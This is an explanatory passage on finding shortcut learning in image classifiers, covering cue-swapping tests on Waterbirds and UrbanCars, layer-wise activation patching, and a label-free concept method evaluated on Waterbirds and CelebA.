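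Group accuracy requires attribute labels, so it has the same weaknesses as the check on labels. Measuring accuracy by background won't reveal that a model relies on a watermark, and the label "chair" is too broad to show a difference between dining chairs and folding chairs. The groups that matter most also tend to be tiny. If a model classifies five of a group's ten photographs correctly, its true accuracy on that group could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 81%.

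A low score in one group may also have a cause other than a shortcut. For example, metal chairs may be hard to recognise as metal because many are painted. Ruling this out requires testing the model on the same object with and without the suspected cue.

### Changing one cue at a time

Wang and Lu made such pairs from Waterbirds and UrbanCars, whose images are objects pasted onto backgrounds. This let them remove or replace only the cue and leave the bird or car unchanged. They then measured how far the model's score for its original answer dropped. A drop shows that the cue contributed to the answer, even if the answer doesn't change.

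Removing the cue from the test images raised worst-group accuracy from 75.8% to 85.7% on Waterbirds and from 47.7% to 63.8% on UrbanCars, so the cue caused some of the errors in those groups. Average accuracy fell by almost three points on both datasets, as expected, since the cue predicts the correct label for most images.

Wang and Lu also tested whether they could remove the cue's effect inside the network. At each layer of the network, they replaced the internal values at the cue's location with those from the image without the cue. In the early layers, this undid most of the cue's effect. In 86% to 93% of the pairs, it no longer did so past a certain layer, typically about 60% of the way through the network. By then, information about the cue had spread to other locations. So if blanking out the background in a late layer changes nothing, the network may still have used it.

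This kind of test only covers cues that someone already suspects and can mark in the image. The researchers also excluded pairs in which the editing failed or left obvious traces, and pairs in which the cue had little effect. Their percentages therefore describe only cues that mattered and don't measure how often networks rely on cues in general.

Object type is particularly hard to test this way. A developer can put a new background behind a wooden chair, but turning the chair into a wooden pan also changes its shape, size and surface. For the wood-and-metal task, photographing more metal chairs and wooden pans is probably easier.

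### Searching without attribute labels

Vitry and colleagues look for shortcuts in a trained model without any attribute labels. Their method needs only images with task labels that the model did not train on:

1. For each class, take the images that the model assigns to it and cut them into patches.
2. Record the model's internal response to each patch and break the responses down into about ten recurring patterns, or "concepts". One concept may respond to sea and another to feathers.
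3. Take the images that the model got wrong. For each one, calculate the small change to the internal response that would most improve the answer.
4. Count how often that change switches each concept on when the model has missed a member of the class, and off when the model has wrongly assigned an image to it.
5. Average the two rates, and flag concepts that score above 0.55.

When the model mistakes a waterbird for a landbird, the bird's feathers are still in the image, but the bird may be standing on land. In that case, the quickest way to correct the prediction is to add "sea". When the model mistakes a landbird for a waterbird, the quickest correction is often to remove "sea". A concept is probably a shortcut if adding it corrects one kind of error and removing it corrects the other.

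To test the method, the researchers suppressed the flagged concepts without retraining the model, then compared the results with suppressing the same number of randomly chosen concepts. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the task is to recognise blond hair and the known shortcut is gender.

| Dataset | Concepts suppressed | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
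| Waterbirds | None | 82.1% | 45.9% |
| Waterbirds | Flagged | 86.4% | 63.8% |
| Waterbirds | Random | 84.8% | 43.7% |
| CelebA | None | 95.3% | 43.4% |
| CelebA | Flagged | 94.9% | 53.8% |
| CelebA | Random | 94.1% | 45.4% |

The Waterbirds result is convincing. The flagged concepts responded to things like vegetation and waves, and they were much more strongly correlated with the background than the other concepts (0.39 against 0.15). The CelebA result is less clear, because the effect of random suppression varied greatly between runs. The flagged concepts were only slightly more correlated with gender than the others (0.16 against 0.12), and some seemed to respond to the shape and length of hair. Gender affects the whole face, so a method that works with small patches can't easily represent it as one concept. On coloured digits, suppression had mixed results.

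The method also depends on the model making mistakes. Without the 40 exceptions in the wood-and-metal photographs, a model that recognises only objects would make no mistakes, and the method would have nothing to analyse. The method could also flag legitimate cues that are sometimes hidden. A waterbird's webbed feet may be under water, for example, so adding "webbed feet" might correct a mistake just as adding "sea" does. Someone therefore has to look at the flagged patches and decide which cues are shortcuts.

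Other methods try to explain a model's answers through concepts or highlighted regions, but their explanations need testing too. *Hide and Seek* (2026) planted a shortcut in two image datasets at 11 strengths, from 0% to 100%, and measured how much models came to depend on it. The explanations from the paper's own method tracked that dependence closely, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.82. None of the three versions of an existing method tracked it reliably on both datasets.

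*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) studies a version of Waterbirds in which the training labels fit the bird and the background equally well. It tests whether a network's internal representations can be used to specify the intended feature. Even if they can, a person has to decide that the intended feature is the bird.
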